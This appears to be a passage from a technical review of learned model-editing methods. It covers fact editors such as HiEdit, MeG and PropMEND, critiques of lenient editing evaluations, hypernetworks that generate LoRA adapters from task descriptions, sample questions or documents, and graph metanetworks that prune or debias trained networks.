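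Before editing, Llama-3-8B scores 36.6% on reliability, so HiEdit's 82.1% is a gain of about 45 points. Locality here means giving correct answers to unrelated questions, and it rises from 38.6% to 48.4% after editing. The edits must therefore have changed many unrelated answers, mostly for the better, so the higher locality score doesn't mean that they left other answers alone.

Does the selector learn anything, or does it simply help to edit fewer layers? Wang and colleagues compared it with random choices of six matrices, using a MEND-style editor. However, the HiEdit scores in that comparison match those they report elsewhere for a MALMEN-style editor, which had better locality. With their MEND-style scores instead, the comparison on Llama-3-8B is:

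| Matrices edited | Reliability | Locality | Score on the earliest edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 (RLEdit) | 80.1% | 27.0% | 63.4% |
| Six at random, in editing only | 81.0% | 30.3% | 69.7% |
| Six at random, in training and editing | 80.1% | 33.6% | 68.0% |
| Six chosen by HiEdit | 83.6% | 41.8% | 73.7% |

Choosing matrices at random gives about half of the improvement on the earliest edits, and the selector adds the rest. Editing the six matrices with the largest gradients gave a reliability of 74.6%, which was worse than editing all 12. KnowledgeEditor had also concentrated its changes away from the largest gradients.

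The selector chose layer 13 for more than 88% of all facts, but its choices varied with the subject. It favoured layers 20 and 24 for questions about music and layers 14 and 15 for questions about causes of death, though this pattern comes from only 32 examples.

### MeG generates a neuron for each question

Wan and colleagues avoid accumulating weight changes. Their system, MeG, leaves the target network's weights unchanged and adds a single neuron to one MLP layer. The neuron gets new weights for every question. For Llama-3-8B, it has 8,192 weights, half for its input and half for its output.

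A diffusion model generates these weights. Diffusion models are best known for making images. They learn to remove noise from examples step by step, until they can start from pure noise and produce something new. MeG works as follows:

1. For each fact, ordinary optimisation finds neuron weights that make the target give the new answer. This produces a library of questions paired with solved weights.
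2. The diffusion model learns to generate the weights from an encoding of the question. A separate text encoder learns to give rephrasings of a question similar encodings.
3. When a user asks a question, a routing network decides whether it concerns an edited fact.
4. If so, the diffusion model generates the weights and the target answers with the extra neuron in place. Otherwise the neuron's weights are all zero, and the target answers as usual.

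To build the routing network, Wan and colleagues assign each edited question a random label from 0 to 9 and train a small classifier to memorise the labels. The classifier puts most of its probability on one label when it sees a memorised question or a close rephrasing, but spreads it over several labels when the question is unfamiliar. MeG measures this spread as entropy and switches the neuron off when the entropy is above a threshold.

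Unlike MEND, which can insert facts that were not in its training data, MeG trains its diffusion model on the facts it has to supply. MeG is therefore more like a compressed store of edits with a flexible index. Adding more facts requires solving for more neurons and training the diffusion model and the router on them.

Wan and colleagues inserted each set of facts in one batch and had the model write its own answers. The table shows reliability, generality and locality on zsRE for Llama-3-8B, in per cent. Locality is the share of answers to unrelated questions that stayed the same.

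| Facts | MEMIT | MALMEN | MeG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 94.5 / 81.0 / 55.6 | 99.3 / 85.1 / 48.0 | 99.9 / 81.4 / 78.7 |
| 2,048 | 94.8 / 77.7 / 49.9 | 99.3 / 74.6 / 47.7 | 99.9 / 76.8 / 84.0 |
| 4,096 | 92.8 / 71.9 / 37.1 | 98.7 / 73.3 / 46.0 | 99.9 / 73.6 / 81.6 |
| 10,000 | 75.7 / 50.9 / 10.5 | 87.2 / 58.0 / 44.7 | 98.9 / 61.3 / 85.0 |

MeG has by far the best locality, and its reliability barely falls as the number of facts grows. Its generality falls almost as steeply as MALMEN's, so it still handles rephrasings worse when there are more facts. The diffusion model helps with generality. When Wan and colleagues replaced it with a plain network, training took 90% less time, but generality at 10,000 facts dropped from 61.3% to 45.5%.

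Much of the locality comes from the router. On Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion weights, the router raised locality from 53.8% to 88.7% after 1,024 edits, and from 48.9% to 91.1% after 10,000. It also lowered generality by three to five points, because it rejects some rephrasings. Even without the router, MeG's locality after 10,000 edits was well above MALMEN's 18.2%. But the rival methods in the table had no router, and one could also be used with MALMEN to switch between the original model and the edited copy.

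After 10,000 edits with MeG, Phi-2's score on the school maths problems of GSM8K rose from 42.8% to 61.2%. This is hard to explain, because the router should have switched the neuron off for nearly all of those problems and left the score unchanged. The tests before and after the edits may have differed in some other way.

### When one new fact changes others

If Australia moved its capital from Canberra to Sydney, a model that learned this should also place the capital in New South Wales. The editors described so far are not trained to account for such consequences. MEND's loss, for example, rewards applying an edit to rephrasings and leaving everything else unchanged.

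Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, put the consequences into the loss. Their editor keeps MEND's basic design and receives the gradient from a plain sentence, such as "Keir Starmer was elected prime minister of the UK". The training program applies the resulting weight change and then tests the target on questions that follow from the sentence, such as which year the prime minister was born. With P such questions q and answers a, the loss for the edit is

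L_edit = −(1/P) Σ log p(aᵢ | qᵢ)

where p is the edited target's probability. As in MEND, a second term penalises changes to unrelated answers. The editor thus has to find a weight change that lets the target combine the new fact with things it already knows.

Liu and colleagues first tested this on RippleEdit, a set of edits with questions about their consequences. For some questions, the answer appears in the edited sentence, so a model can succeed by copying. MEND raised accuracy on these from 11.6% to 64.5%. When the answer didn't appear in the sentence, MEND lowered accuracy from 9.2% to 8.2%, while PropMEND raised it to 22.4%. Putting the sentence before the question, without editing the model, also gave 22.4%.

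Many of RippleEdit's questions concern obscure people the target has no information about, so Liu and colleagues wrote a second test around well-known entities. Each edit describes an invented person or company connected to three real entities. For example, Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, lived in South Korea and retired to China. The target then has to name the currency of the country where he was born. Some test questions use countries or other entities that never appeared in the editor's training, some use new relations (such as "currency of"), and some use both. The target was Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small open model.

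| Real entities / relations | Unedited | MEMIT | PropMEND | Larger PropMEND | Fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen / seen | 8.0% | 16.0% | 64.0% | 98.5% | 63.1% |
| New / seen | 6.8% | 16.1% | 34.7% | 42.2% | 59.4% |
| Seen / new | 10.5% | 13.9% | 33.3% | 42.9% | 58.6% |
| New / new | 9.1% | 9.6% | 17.7% | 17.8% | 51.9% |

The last column shows that the target can still handle new entities and relations when the fact is in its input, so most of the drop from 64.0% to 17.7% must come from the editor. The editor seems to have learned to connect new facts to particular entities and relations, and to have only a weak general ability to connect them to whatever the target knows. This is clearer with the larger editor, which has 3.4 billion weights, more than twice as many as the target, and trained on 30,000 examples instead of 4,000. It nearly solved the questions with familiar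 entities and relations but gained only 0.1 points when both were new. Training on a wider range of relations might help more than adding examples of the same ones.

The training questions matter far more than the other design choices. In a version that edits five layers, replacing the questions about consequences with rephrasings cut accuracy on seen entities and relations from 56.7% to 10.6%. Liu and colleagues tested only single edits, so PropMEND may also drift as edits accumulate. Their tests used only short answers, but they noticed that the edited models tended to write worse when a question called for a long one.

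### How much do the scores owe to the tests?

Many fact-editing scores are measured with a lenient method called teacher forcing. As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains, the model receives the question together with the correct answer and predicts every token of the answer in a single pass. Each prediction therefore follows the correct earlier tokens, even if the model would have written something else. Suppose a model gets each token of a four-token answer right 90% of the time when the earlier tokens are correct. Its score under teacher forcing would be 90%, but it would write the whole answer correctly on its own only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time.

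Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, compared this with a more realistic test. They added instructions to the question, let the model write until it stopped, and had another language model judge the answer. The usual tests also cut the output to the length of the correct answer and give credit for partly correct answers. On questions that Llama-2-7B had originally got wrong, six editing methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, while such methods score roughly 96% in the usual tests. These were single edits, so no drift had built up. After only 1,000 accumulated edits, average success fell to about 10%.

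The six methods average 38.5%, but their scores differ widely. GRACE and WISE, which store edits in added memory, scored 1.2% and 21.6%, while the other four average 52%. Yang, Sun and colleagues attribute the sharp drop in GRACE's and WISE's scores mainly to false text that the model writes after the correct answer. Users would see this text too. A stricter limit on length might remove it, but nobody can cut an answer to the right length without knowing the answer.

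Methods that look equal under the old test can also score very differently in the realistic one. For single zsRE edits to Llama-2-7B, MEND and ROME scored 96.7% and 96.4% with teacher forcing, but 28.8% and 74.1% in the realistic test. On Mistral-7B, the order was reversed, with MEND scoring 71.9% and ROME 60.8% in the realistic test. The realistic test therefore doesn't settle whether trained editors or formulas are better.

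This objection probably applies to the zsRE results for RLEdit, HiEdit and AlphaEdit, because their evaluations compare predicted tokens with the target answer and rely on code from earlier editing work. The standard CounterFact score is an even weaker test, because it counts an edit as a success if the new answer is more probable than the old one, even if the model would output neither. When Wang and colleagues required the new answer's tokens to be the model's top choices, reliability on Llama-3-8B after 8,000 edits fell from 66.5% to 31.7% for HiEdit, from 66.4% to 27.9% for RLEdit, and from 73.1% to 11.6% for AlphaEdit, which went from the best of the three to the worst.

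PropMEND's scores are less prone to inflation from teacher forcing, because the edited models generated their own answers and a language model graded them. Wan and colleagues report scores both with and without teacher forcing. For MALMEN on Llama-3-8B with 10,000 zsRE facts, removing teacher forcing lowered reliability from 94.7% to 87.2%, generality from 80.9% to 58.0%, and locality from 85.9% to 44.7%. On CounterFact, the same change barely affected MALMEN's reliability or generality, probably because most of the answers are very short.

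## Can a network generate the weights for a new skill or document?

MEND and its successors change a model's answers to particular questions. A newer group of editors takes a task description, a batch of sample questions or an entire document, and generates a weight change that should make the target model better at the whole task or able to answer questions about the document.

### Why these editors generate adapters

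Like MEND, these editors avoid generating whole weight matrices. They produce LoRA adapters instead. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the target's matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin ones:

W̃ = W + BA

For a 4096 × 4096 matrix W, B is 4096 × r and A is r × 4096, where r is the adapter's rank. At rank 8, A and B together hold 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in W. MEND's change for a single token has the same form, with a rank of one.

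Engineers normally find A and B by fine-tuning them on examples of one task. They can then remove the adapter or swap it for another without changing the target. But each new task needs its own training run. In *Drag-and-Drop LLMs*, Liang, Tang and colleagues (2025) put the training time at half a day on four A100 GPUs even for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has half a billion weights. A trained generator replaces that run with one forward pass.

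*Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) used a hypernetwork to produce small extra layers for a language model from a written task description. *Task-Agnostic Low-Rank Adapters for Unseen English Dialects* (2023) claims to be the first to use a hypernetwork to generate LoRA adapters for adapting a model to a new domain. The hypernetwork's input was a list of numbers describing a dialect's features, which experts had to supply.

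### From a task description to an adapter

Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-LoRA*, built a generator whose only input is a short description of the task, such as naming the capital of a given country. It works in three steps:

1. A ready-made text encoder turns the description into a list of 1,024 numbers, and a small layer compresses them to 64.
2. The generator attaches two learned labels. One marks a layer of the target and the other marks which of two attention matrices to change.
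3. A small network turns the combined list into A and B for that matrix.

The generator handles all layers in one batch. For Mistral-7B at rank 8, the full adapter has 3.4 million parameters, about 0.05% as many as the target model. Most of the generator's parameters are in its last layer, which grows with the size of the output. The largest version has 55 million parameters and outputs the adapter's A and B matrices together. The smallest outputs a single row or column at a time and has 5 million parameters, not many more than one adapter.

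The training data covers 479 language tasks, from sorting lists to judging restaurant reviews. GPT-4o mini wrote the task descriptions, and training used 128 per task.

### Copying adapters or minimising errors

Charakorn and colleagues compared two training signals, which correspond to the regression and objective-based approaches to amortisation. Let h(z) be the adapter generated from description z. In the first approach, an engineer fine-tunes an adapter Δᵢ for each training task and the generator learns to copy it:

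minimise the average of |Δᵢ − h(zᵢ)|

The second approach needs no existing adapters. The training program adds the generated adapter to the frozen target, runs the target on examples of the task, and passes the error back into the generator:

minimise the average of L(target with h(zᵢ), examples of task i)

Copying takes less compute, because the target doesn't have to run while the generator trains. Charakorn and colleagues think a consumer GPU would be enough for it, whereas passing errors back through the target takes much more memory.

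Copying works well for storing adapters. A generator trained to copy nine task-specific adapters matched their average score of 73.3%, compared with 57.8% for the unedited target. (The paper's table gives 55.8% for the unedited target, averaged over ten tasks.) On tasks outside the training set, copying did clearly worse than training on the target's error. After about ten hours of training with each method, generators trained by copying averaged 61.8% on ten benchmarks, and those trained on the target's error averaged 66.3%.

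This is probably because two adapters can do the same thing with very different numbers. In a layer with a single weight, an adapter with B = 2 and A = 3 adds 6 to that weight, and so does one with B = −2 and A = −3. If two similar tasks have these two adapters, a generator that minimises squared differences will output their average, B = 0 and A = 0, which does nothing. The second signal avoids this problem because both adapters give the target the same error. At rank 8 there are infinitely many equivalent pairs, since any invertible 8 × 8 matrix R turns B and A into BR⁻¹ and RA, which have the same product.

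Charakorn and colleagues looked for this problem in their own 479 adapters by comparing each one with adapters fine-tuned on three of the benchmarks. Adapters whose task descriptions resembled a benchmark's tended to do somewhat better on it (correlations of 0.14 to 0.27), but their A and B matrices were no closer to those of the adapter fine-tuned on that benchmark (correlations between −0.01 and 0.01).

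Comparing the products BA instead raised the correlations to between 0.17 and 0.38, so the arbitrary split into A and B was part of the problem. Han and colleagues consider it crucial to account for symmetries when generating weights, but a generator trained to copy the products, which removes this symmetry, did no better on new tasks. Fine-tuning on two related tasks can also lead to solutions that differ in more than how BA is split.

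*From Instance Training to Instruction Learning* (2024) combines the two signals. It first trains its hypernetwork to help a language model predict ordinary text, then guides the generated weights with adapters fine-tuned on groups of similar tasks.

### How good are the generated adapters?

For the main test, Charakorn and colleagues trained on the target's error and tested on benchmarks that were not among the training tasks. The table shows Mistral-7B's accuracy. The eight tasks in the first column are seven question sets, mostly multiple-choice, and a set of short programming problems. HumanEval is a second programming test.

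| Method | Eight tasks | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited target | 60.0% | 40.9% | 37.2% |
| Task description in the prompt | 65.8% | 40.9% | 39.0% |
| Three examples in the prompt | 66.5% | 40.9% | 37.2% |
| One adapter trained on all the training tasks | 71.9% | 47.5% | 39.6% |
| Text-to-LoRA, largest version | 73.9% | 45.8% | 39.2% |
| Adapter trained on the task itself | 75.8% | 53.5% | – |

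Text-to-LoRA does better than either kind of prompt. But the three prompts have identical GSM8K scores, as they do with the paper's other two target models, so the prompts probably weren't varied for that test. HumanEval has no training examples to put in a prompt.

The most informative baseline is the single adapter trained on all the training tasks, which does not change with the description. It achieves most of Text-to-LoRA's improvement over the unedited target and scores slightly higher than Text-to-LoRA on GSM8K and HumanEval. Across all ten tasks, Text-to-LoRA averages 67.7% to the adapter's 66.3% on Mistral-7B, and 76.9% to 76.5% on Llama-3.1-8B.

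Even this small lead is partly due to selection, because 67.7% is the best of several training runs. The same version of the generator scored as low as 65.8% with different numbers of tasks and training steps. Generating a separate adapter for each task therefore seems to help a little, but much less than it appears to in a comparison with the unedited target.

The adapters trained on each task are an uneven standard for judging Text-to-LoRA. On HellaSwag, which asks for the best ending to a passage, the task's own adapter scored 92.6% and Text-to-LoRA scored 66.5%. That difference accounts for the whole gap between them in the eight-task average. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, the task's own adapter scored 69.9%, below the unedited target's 72.8%, because it had overfitted its training examples. Text-to-LoRA scored 82.1%.

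The description matters too. When the generator that had copied nine adapters was given new descriptions of the right task, the target averaged 72.2%. Strings of random characters gave 63.5%, and descriptions of the wrong task gave 51.4%, which is worse than the unedited target. The result with random strings is still about six points higher than the unedited target's, so some of the benefit must come from changes that help on almost any of these tasks.

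Generating an adapter takes little computation. Charakorn and colleagues estimate 0.86 trillion operations for generating an adapter and processing one question, compared with 4.18 trillion for processing the same question when three examples precede it. The adapter is generated only once, so the saving grows with the number of questions. However, a system that keeps the processed examples in memory would also avoid repeating most of the computation.

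### Adapters from sample questions

Drag-and-Drop LLMs generates a complete adapter from sample questions without their answers, using 128 questions for commonsense tasks. A small text encoder turns the questions into lists of numbers, and a stack of convolutional layers expands these into the adapter's weights. On one A100 GPU, this takes 0.11 seconds for a target model with half a billion weights and up to 0.73 seconds for one with seven billion.

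Liang and colleagues train the generator only to reproduce saved adapters. For each of seven commonsense datasets, they fine-tune an adapter for 75 steps, then save a copy at each of the next 50. They train the generator on the copies from six datasets and hold out the seventh for testing. Text-to-LoRA had poor results with this kind of training, so a large gain on the held-out dataset would be surprising.

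Liang and colleagues do report a large gain, 21 points on average. Their abstract describes the gains as improvements over the strongest training adapters, but the tables calculate them from the average accuracy of those adapters. Some of the adapters are very poor outside their own dataset. The one trained on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, scored zero on five of the other six datasets, probably because it still answered in the yes/no format. The paper's appendix allows a stricter comparison:

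| Held-out dataset | Unedited target | Average of the other adapters | Best of the other adapters | Drag-and-Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-easy | 54.8% | 37.5% | 64.3% | 68.6% |
| OpenBookQA | 16.6% | 30.2% | 46.2% | 40.8% |
| ARC-challenge | 38.3% | 39.5% | 53.4% | 51.6% |
| PIQA | 16.6% | 40.5% | 80.4% | 87.9% |
| HellaSwag | 26.5% | 22.4% | 46.7% | 25.9% |
| BoolQ | 37.0% | 13.5% | 44.6% | 44.9% |
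| WinoGrande | 50.2% | 38.8% | 52.8% | 50.0% |

Drag-and-Drop outperforms the best existing adapter on three of the seven datasets, and on one of those, BoolQ, by only 0.3 points. This baseline may be too demanding, because picking the best adapter for each dataset requires labelled test data. But a single adapter does almost as well as Drag-and-Drop. The one trained on ARC-easy averages 50.1% on the other six datasets, compared with 50.2% for Drag-and-Drop.

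These scores are weak evidence of skill. PIQA questions have two possible answers, so guessing should score about 50%. The unedited target scored 16.6%, so it must often have failed to answer in the expected format. An adapter could raise this score a lot just by fixing the format, which would explain how training on ARC-easy's science questions raised the PIQA score to 80.4%. On BoolQ, which has yes/no questions, even Drag-and-Drop scored below 50%.

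Maths is a better test because the unedited target already does reasonably well. With a target of 1.5 billion weights, Drag-and-Drop raised accuracy on GSM8K from 64.4% to 66.3% but lowered it from 29.3% to 23.9% on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. The best existing adapter scored 68.6% on GSM8K and 30.2% on MATH.

The results also depend on having enough datasets. When Liang and colleagues trained the generator on four commonsense datasets and tested it on three, it still beat the average of the existing adapters by 11.4 points. When they trained it on three and tested it on four, the gain was 0.8 points.

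### Storing a document in an adapter

A generator can't supply the specific information in a document by improving the target's format. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to put that information into an adapter, so the target can answer questions without having the document in its prompt.

They build on context distillation, in which a model learns to give the same answers without a document that it would give with one. For document c and question x, the loss is

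KL(target's answer given x and c ‖ adapted target's answer given x alone)

Ordinary context distillation minimises this loss separately for each document. Doc-to-LoRA amortises the work by training one generator on many documents, with questions from a language model. It handles a new document in three steps:

1. The frozen target reads the document, and the generator collects its internal states at every layer.
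2. For each layer, an attention mechanism with eight learned queries condenses the states of all the tokens into eight lists of numbers. The number of lists stays the same however long the text is.
3. Each list becomes one row of A and one column of B, which together give a rank-8 change to one MLP matrix in that layer.

The generator has 309 million parameters, many more than Text-to-LoRA's. For a long document, it produces a separate adapter for each chunk and places them side by side. With two chunks, the combined change is

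(B₁ B₂)(A₁; A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

where the semicolon stacks A₁ on top of A₂. This is the same as adding the two changes together, which is also how MEND combines its edits.

In the first test, the target had to recall a four-digit number hidden in distracting text. The generator had trained on texts of at most 256 tokens. The target, Gemma-2-2B, can read about 8,000 tokens at a time, but with generated adapters it recalled the number almost perfectly from texts of up to 40,000 tokens. Accuracy gradually fell on longer texts, plausibly because the added changes interfered with each other, as MEND's edits do. For a text of 128,000 tokens, the adapter needed less than 50 megabytes of extra memory, while putting the text in the prompt needed more than 12 gigabytes.

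This is an easy test of understanding, because the kind of fact the generator has to keep is known in advance. On SQuAD, a set of varied questions about short passages, the adapted target reached 82.5% of its score with the passage in the prompt. Shortening the passage in the prompt to 40% of its length worked about as well. Generating the adapter took less than a second, and the adapter did better than ordinary context distillation with limited time and computation. Putting the text in the prompt is still more accurate when it fits and there are only a few questions, but an adapter is more attractive for many questions about one long text.

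According to *vSFT* (2026), later generators turn code repositories and instructions for AI agents into adapters. *vSFT* uses a generator to update an agent's weights repeatedly in response to written feedback.

### Editing adapters along an attribute

If similar adapters lay close together, an editor could start from an existing adapter and adjust one property, rather than generating a new one. The best test of this is *Adapters as Data* (Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues, 2026), which used a public collection of about 65,000 rank-one adapters for an image generator. Each adapter makes the generator draw one artificial person and is labeled for attributes such as baldness or glasses.

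They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a code and then reconstructs the input, on about 5,700 of these adapters. Linear regression then found the direction v in which the codes change with an attribute. To edit an adapter with code z, they compute

z′ = z + γv

and decode the result into a new adapter. Raising γ gradually made one person's hair recede until he was bald, while his skin tone and expression stayed the same. Edits for gender and glasses also worked well, but the one for an oval face had almost no visible effect.

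The same regression on the raw adapter weights produced a comparable transition to baldness, so these edits didn't need the autoencoder. But the autoencoder's codes tolerated random changes better. When Grävinghoff and colleagues added noise at three-quarters of the population's spread, most of the raw adapters produced textures instead of faces, while the altered codes still produced recognisable people.

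The face adapters' raw weights were much better organised than those in Text-to-LoRA's collection, where similar tasks didn't have similar A and B matrices. The face adapters were all trained the same way and differ mainly in the person they show, which may be why simple directions work. It is unclear whether the same would hold for language skills, which vary in many more ways.

The experiment also has weaknesses. The autoencoder visibly alters faces even without an edit. The collection covers only 9,256 people, most of them with several adapters. Grävinghoff and colleagues split it by adapter rather than by person, so the test set can include people from the training set.

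### New skills or mixtures of old ones?

A generator trained to reproduce existing weights might memorise them and return the closest match or a blend of several, so its output could work well without containing anything new. *Position: Weight Space Should Be a First-Class Generative AI Modality* (2026) is more optimistic and argues that generated weights often match fine-tuning with a tiny fraction of the compute. But a generator that had memorised weights could also match fine-tuning on familiar tasks, so the important test is performance on unfamiliar ones.

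Liang and colleagues found that an earlier generator, RPG, reproduced working adapters for datasets from its training but largely failed on new ones. In *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold*, Saragih, Cao and Balaji (2025) report that their generator of image classifiers produces weights that match or beat conventionally trained ones on tasks from the training distribution. They describe using it with sample images as retrieving pre-trained weights.

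For language skills, most of the evidence suggests that generators select and mix existing adapters. Averaging the weights of all the training adapters raised Mistral-7B from 55.8% to 60.9% on Text-to-LoRA's ten benchmarks. Generators trained to copy those adapters scored slightly more, at 61.8%, so on unfamiliar tasks they may be producing something close to the average. Liang and colleagues don't report a comparison with averaged adapters for Drag-and-Drop, which would show how much its sample questions contribute.

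Training on the target's error works better than averaging, but choosing among existing adapters works almost as well as that training. Arrow Routing, which chooses adapters automatically, scored 70.7% on Text-to-LoRA's eight tasks, compared with 73.9% for Text-to-LoRA. The comparison is indirect because Arrow Routing used different adapters and training tasks.

Programming is the strongest candidate for a new skill, since Charakorn and colleagues say that Text-to-LoRA's training tasks included no code generation. The adapters it generated raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, from 43.1% to 51.9%. But simply averaging the training adapters gave 47.1%, and the largest generator's score ranged from 44.3% to 52.1% across training runs. On HumanEval, the gain was only two points. Mistral-7B could already program, and the adapters probably helped it use that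 ability more reliably.

Doc-to-LoRA differs because the information comes from the input. The adapter for a hidden four-digit number has to encode that number, which choosing among general-purpose skills could not supply. Charakorn and colleagues also generated adapters from the internal states of a model that processes images, and a text-only target model could then classify the images from the adapter alone. These adapters give the target information it didn't have, although the target still relies on its existing abilities to use that information.

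## Can an editor read a whole network and rewrite it?

MEND, Text-to-LoRA and the other editors described so far each learn to change one target model, so a new target needs a new editor. Pruning predictors fitted to one model's masks have the same limitation. A metanetwork takes all the weights of a network as its input, so a single editor can change many networks, including some that weren't in its training data. This could help anyone who has to make the same kind of change to many networks, such as shrinking hundreds of classifiers or reducing their bias.

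### Turning a network into a graph

Graph metanetworks represent the target as a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges. Each neuron becomes a node that carries the neuron's offset, and each weight becomes an edge that carries the weight. The toy network from the first section, f(x) = 2·relu(x) + relu(x − 1), turns into:

- four nodes: the input, unit A (offset 0), unit B (offset −1) and the output
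- four edges: input to A (1), input to B (1), A to output (2) and B to output (1)

The graph contains all the weights, so a program can change them and then turn the graph back into a network. In a convolutional network, each node stands for a channel, the output of one filter. An edge between two channels holds the grid of weights that connects them, nine for a 3 × 3 filter.

The nodes of a graph have no order, which suits the permutation symmetry of hidden neurons. But some nodes must stay distinct, such as two inputs that represent a person's age and income. Many designs therefore label the nodes. All hidden neurons in a layer share one label, and each input and output gets its own.

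### How message passing produces an edit

A graph neural network gives each node and each edge a list of numbers, computed at first from the offsets and weights. It then updates these lists in rounds:

1. For every edge, a small network computes a message from the edge's numbers and those of the two nodes it joins.
2. Each node's numbers change according to the messages on its edges. The messages are combined in a way that ignores their order, such as taking the sum, average or maximum.
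3. Each edge's numbers change according to the new numbers at its two ends.

After the last round, another small network turns each edge's numbers into a change to the weight that edge represents. The metanetwork uses the same small networks everywhere in the graph, so it can have far fewer weights than its target.

As an example, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Meta Pruning via Graph Metanetworks*, compute the message from node i to node j as

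m = p(vᵢ) ⊙ q(vⱼ) ⊙ eᵢⱼ

where vᵢ and vⱼ are the nodes' lists, eᵢⱼ is the edge's list, and p and q are small networks. Each node then receives the mean, standard deviation, maximum and minimum of its messages.

A made-up rule for the toy network shows why reordering the hidden units only reorders the edit. The rule adds up each hidden unit's offset and the weights on its edges, then lowers the unit's outgoing weight by a tenth of that sum. The sum is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 for unit A and −1 + 1 + 1 = 1 for unit B, so A's outgoing weight goes from 2 to 1.7 and B's from 1 to 0.9. Listing B first doesn't change either sum, so A's weight still becomes 1.7 and B's still becomes 0.9.

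This is the equivariance that the first section asked of an editor. If θ is the list of weights, P is a reordering of hidden neurons and F is the editor, then

F(Pθ) = P·F(θ)

Without this property, an editor could give two different edits for two listings of the same function.

Information moves one edge per round of message passing, so after five rounds a node's numbers can reflect nodes up to five edges away. An edit to an early layer may depend on what later layers do with its output, so many designs send messages both forwards and backwards.

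### One objective for many requirements

Rules for a network often arrive after its training. A new law may restrict which personal data it can use, or an audit may find that it treats two groups differently. Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2025), in *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators*, train graph metanetworks to edit finished networks so that they meet such requirements. Their training objective is

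minimise the average over networks f of D(f, f′) + λ · r(f′)

Here f is a network from the model population and f′ is the version the metanetwork returns. D is the expected distance between their outputs, measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence on sample inputs. The function r measures how badly f′ violates the requirement, and λ sets the weight given to r.

Suppose r counts the remaining weights, and removing one particular weight would raise D by 0.02. With λ = 0.01, removing it lowers λr by only 0.01, so the best edit keeps it. With λ = 0.05, removing it lowers λr by 0.05, which is more than the increase in D, so the best edit removes it.

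Like MEND, the metanetwork learns without examples of correct edits. MEND trains on many requests to edit a single target network, whereas this metanetwork learns to apply one request to many targets. The requirement and λ are fixed during training, so a user who wants a different balance needs another metanetwork.

Training the metanetwork requires sample inputs from the task, but they don't have to be the ones that the target networks learned from. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues used a separate, much smaller set. Editing requires only the weights, so an outside auditor with similar data for training the metanetwork could edit a network without its owner's data.

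The metanetwork outputs changes to the original network's weights rather than new weights. A learned factor that starts at 0.1 scales these changes, so the edits are small at the start of training.

### Making a count differentiable

Some requirements are counts, such as the number of weights or input features a network uses. A count has no useful gradient, and neither do the hard masks that choose which weights to edit.

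Kalogeropoulos and colleagues get around this by having the metanetwork output two scores for each weight, k for keeping it and d for deleting it. A softmax turns these into a number between 0 and 1:

m = e^(k/τ) / (e^(k/τ) + e^(d/τ))

The temperature τ controls how sharp the choice is. If k is one point higher than d, m is 0.73 at τ = 1 and 0.98 at τ = 0.25. The sum of m over all the weights is a smooth version of the count, and it replaces r in the objective.

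In the network the user will get, however, each weight is either kept or removed, so the training program rounds each m to 0 or 1 when it runs the edited network. It uses the smooth values when it computes the gradient. This trick, called a straight-through estimator, gives a slightly wrong gradient but tests the network the user will get.

The fairness requirement has a similar problem because it depends on which answer the network picks. A softmax with a temperature again replaces this hard choice during training.

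### Three tests on small networks

For the tests, Kalogeropoulos and colleagues trained 4,000 small networks on each of two tables of personal data. Adult contains census records for predicting whether someone has a high income, and Bank Marketing contains records for predicting whether a customer will accept an offer. The networks have one to four hidden layers of 32 to 64 neurons, with varying activation functions and shortcuts between layers. The researchers saved each network at three points during training, which gave 12,000 networks per table, some of them deliberately poor.

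They varied λ to get a trade-off curve for each requirement, with the size of the violation on one axis and the distance from the original outputs on the other. A method beats another if its curve is lower, because it meets the requirement equally well while changing the outputs less. The final comparison was on networks and records not used in training.

**Using fewer input features.** European data-protection law requires organisations to process only the data they need. The metanetwork chooses which inputs to switch off and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. One comparison method shuffles each feature in turn, measures how much the predictions worsen, and switches off the least important features. Another does the same, then trains a new network on the remaining features to imitate the original. The metanetwork performed best on both tabular datasets, and its lead grew as more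 features were removed.

Surprisingly, a single edit beat a network trained specifically for the job. One possible reason is that the new network had to use the features from the ranking, while the metanetwork picks features for each target. When the metanetwork chose features but left the other weights unchanged, it sometimes did better than the ranking. Comparing both methods on the same features would show how much the rewritten weights contribute.

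**Reducing bias.** Bias is measured here as the largest gap between groups in either the true positive rate or the false positive rate. Suppose a network recognises 60% of high-earning men but only 45% of high-earning women, and wrongly labels 8% of other men and 5% of other women as high earners. The gaps are 15 and 3 points, so the bias is 15 points. On the Adult dataset, with gender as the sensitive attribute, the metanetwork changed the outputs less than four standard correction methods did at the same level of bias. But the metanetwork is trained to minimise this change, and the other methods weren't designed to. Plotting each method's accuracy against its bias would be a fairer test.

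To prune a network, the metanetwork removes individual weights and can adjust the rest. It beat random removal, removal by gradient size, and simplified versions of two better-known methods, SNIP and Lottery Ticket. Adjusting the remaining weights helped most when few were left. An engineer would normally run a full round of fine-tuning after pruning, but this test didn't include that step for any of the competing methods.

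The metanetwork takes about 0.03 seconds to make an edit. In the feature task, ranking the features and training a new network take about 32 seconds, though the ranking may account for much of that. The bias-correction methods take between 0.08 and 4.4 seconds. For pruning, speed is not a reason to prefer the metanetwork, because the other methods all take less than half a second and the simplest take 0.003 seconds.

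The larger requirement is a population of trained networks. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues repeated the pruning test with fewer training networks. With 10% of them (fewer than 1,200), the metanetwork still beat every competing method except at the ends of the curve. With 25% it was clearly ahead along the whole curve, and going from 50% to 100% made little difference. However, all these networks had learned the same task, and few organisations have even several hundred networks trained on one task.

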